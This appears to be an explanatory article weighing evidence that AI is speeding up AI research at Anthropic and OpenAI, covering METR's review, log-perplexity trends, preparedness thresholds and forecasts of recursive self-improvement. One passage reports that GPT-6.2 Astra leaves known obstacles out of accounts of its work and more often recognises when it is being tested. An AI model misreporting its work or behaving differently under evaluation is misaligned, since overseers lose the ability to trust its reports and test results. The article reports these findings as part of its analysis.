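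In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The percentage alone is weak evidence about speed, because AI may lead many routine tasks while a few human decisions still determine how quickly the next model arrives.

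Anthropic's public estimates of its acceleration have tended to be lower than METR's. According to thezvi, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more. METR judged that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

This affects Anthropic's safety rules, which require stronger precautions once AI speeds up AI research past certain thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks the later evidence shows that Anthropic has also passed its threshold for "dramatic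 acceleration".

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI has published a measure that covers an earlier stage of training. It tested 13 base models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed sample of text from its own code. Base models have finished pretraining but not the later stages. At each point in the sample, the model assigns a probability p to the token that comes next. The average of −log p is called log-perplexity, and it falls as the model predicts better.

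*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these results. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026, by about 0.156 a year. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity, a measure of a model's uncertainty about the next token, used to fall by about 2% a year and now falls by about 14%.

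That doesn't mean OpenAI is making progress seven times as fast. Nobody has shown that a given fall in log-perplexity always brings the same rise in benchmark scores. The steeper line also covers less than a year. And since the sample is code from a single company, training on more similar code could improve the score without improving anything else as much. The data are still a reason to take the acceleration at Anthropic seriously, because they come from another company and show a change at around the same time.

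OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rates Astra "High" in AI self-improvement, one of the dangers the company tracks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that Sol falls below that level.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, defines two levels of AI research capability. A model is High if, compared with 2024, it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Critical means fully automated AI research. A model reaches this level if it can work as a superhuman research scientist, or if it helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

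By these definitions, High depends on how useful a model is to researchers and doesn't directly measure how fast the company advances. A good assistant for every researcher might double the pace, or might do much less if researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments. The second test for Critical does measure pace, and requires progress five times as fast as in 2024. That is well above the upper end of METR's range for Anthropic, although the two companies' baselines aren't the same.

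According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI describes Astra as its first externally released model to reach High, which leaves open whether an internal model reached it earlier. According to the system card, both new models are more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they describe their work. In research, people have to spend time checking an assistant that hides its difficulties. GPT-6.2 Astra also shows more signs of recognizing when it is being tested, so its test results are a less reliable guide to its behavior in ordinary use.

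### One rise in pace, or a pace that keeps rising

A useful tool may double a company's pace from then on without speeding it up any further. An intelligence explosion requires a feedback loop in which each new model increases the pace again. METR's ratio of 1.9 is consistent with both because it compares the average pace in two periods.

Suppose, using illustrative figures, that Anthropic's score had been rising by 15 points a year until October 2025. In one case, it then rises by 29 points a year indefinitely. In the other, the pace jumps to 20 points a year for reasons unrelated to AI, then doubles every year because of AI.

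| Date | Points gained since October 2025, single rise | Points gained, pace keeps rising |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 14.5 | 12 |
| October 2026 | 29 | 29 |
| April 2027 | 43.5 | 53 |
| October 2027 | 58 | 87 |

The cases never differ by more than 3 points in the first year, and a single score can be wrong by that much. By October 2027 they differ by 29 points. In the second case, the pace in October 2026 is 40 points a year, which is 2.7 times the old rate, although the average pace for the year is only 1.9 times the old rate. METR mentions hints that some growth rates have recently risen further, and says it may have underestimated the acceleration if it gave these hints too little weight.

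The published estimates have also risen, from at least 1.5 to about 1.7 and then 1.9, but this is only slight evidence that the pace is rising. A steadily rising pace would gradually raise the estimates as new models are added to the graph, but chance could also explain the increase, since all three figures lie within METR's interval.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist gave a sceptical reading of METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that dates from 2024. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited that speedup to AI coding assistants, which weren't good enough at the time. Anthropic's scores also began to rise about twice as fast, but not until late 2025.

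On this view, each company sped up once, and Anthropic benefited from reasoning models later than the others. If AI assistance had caused a further doubling everywhere, frontier AI progress should now be four times as fast as it was before 2024, and nostalgebraist sees no sign of that. The argument explains why Anthropic's earlier growth might have been unusually slow, which is one of the weaknesses METR mentions.

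METR can partly agree, since it thinks other causes mattered a lot in late 2025. But it had access to Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning and still concluded that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted so much of that evidence that readers can't tell how well it rebuts nostalgebraist's argument. OpenAI's log-perplexity figures are harder to explain by reinforcement learning because they come from base models. Reinforcement learning applied after pretraining, as is usual, can't directly account for the change in February 2026. Some other improvement in pretraining could, whether or not AI helped produce it.

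A third possibility is that progress jumped once and then continued at a faster pace than before. Anthropic's Mythos models are larger than its earlier Opus models, and a larger model can bring a sudden, one-time gain. According to dprkay, METR's evidence counts against a jump with no change in pace afterwards. But a jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the graph quite well. Part of METR's doubling would then be a one-time gain, but some of the acceleration would still be lasting.

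Another year of scores would help separate these explanations, but may not be enough. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. If models solve nearly all the problems in a benchmark, their scores will level off even if their progress is still accelerating.

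A more direct test would measure how much each model helps to produce the next. A company could randomly limit some research projects to the previous generation of models and compare their progress with that of the other projects. If each generation helped more than the one before, by a growing margin that was enough to offset the rising difficulty of research, the pace of progress would keep rising. If later generations added little, the pace would probably have risen only once. The experiment would slow some of the company's research, which may be why no company has published one at this scale.

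Knowing the loop times would help as well. The dates for Models 2, 3 and 4 suggest that Anthropic finishes a significant training run every month or two in 2026. The loop time could be longer, because the runs may overlap, with Anthropic starting to train one model before it could learn anything from the last. Some of the models may also be versions of the same underlying model. In dprkay's view, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 share their pretraining with public models, which they beat by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate.

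### Forecasts from this evidence

Forecasters had expected AI to speed up research less than METR's figures suggest. In early 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI had made engineering at AI companies about 1.4 times as fast at the start of the year, and that this had since risen to about 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic. If engineering made up half of a research cycle, making it 1.6 times as fast would make the whole cycle about 1.2 times as fast. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected an overall speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

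Those estimates could have been right when people made them, since the first came before the announcement of Mythos. Either AI's contribution grew a good deal during 2026, which would be evidence that the pace is rising, or METR's 80% figure is too high.

METR gives no date for full automation. It saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute, including compute for experiments, that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident of this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information. This is some evidence against the idea that a shortage of compute for experiments is already holding research back, but it covers only one year and the supporting details are redacted.

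Others have made bolder claims. METR's report leads thezvi to conclude that AI is accelerating research several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. He writes that a "naive extrapolation" puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027. He considers nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

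Such dates depend heavily on the shape of the curve. Suppose Claude led 1% of research tasks in February 2026 and 26% in August. If its share keeps rising by about 4 points a month, it will reach 90% around the end of 2027. If it follows an S-shaped curve, as the adoption of new technologies often does, it will pass 90% by February 2027. Two measurements can't show which curve is right, and the share could also stall at 50% if the remaining work is much harder. Even a 90% share wouldn't show how much faster the company was moving, because the last 10% of tasks could take most of the time.

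Naam, the most detailed critic of these forecasts, estimates that the feedback loop is far too weak to sustain itself. He also compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Many forecasters extrapolate the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete at a given success rate. Influential forecasts suggest that by 2027 AI should manage tasks that take people years. Naam finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research, where goals are often unclear and results hard to judge. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's models could complete at an 80% success rate in the company's own work grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's measure would predict. Naam adds that the leaders of the AI Futures Project, in their recent updates, still expect a singularity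 fairly soon.

Naam's evidence is a good reason to distrust dates that assume AI will soon do long research projects alone. Like the OpenAI figures he used earlier, it is less informative about AI that works alongside people, which is how Anthropic's staff mostly use it. Naam also uses very little data from Anthropic, which he says has released less detail than OpenAI. His findings and METR's conflict only if one reads Anthropic's recent pace as a sign that AI will run the whole process within a year. That would require AI to get much better at the long, poorly defined work on which Naam finds it improving slowly.
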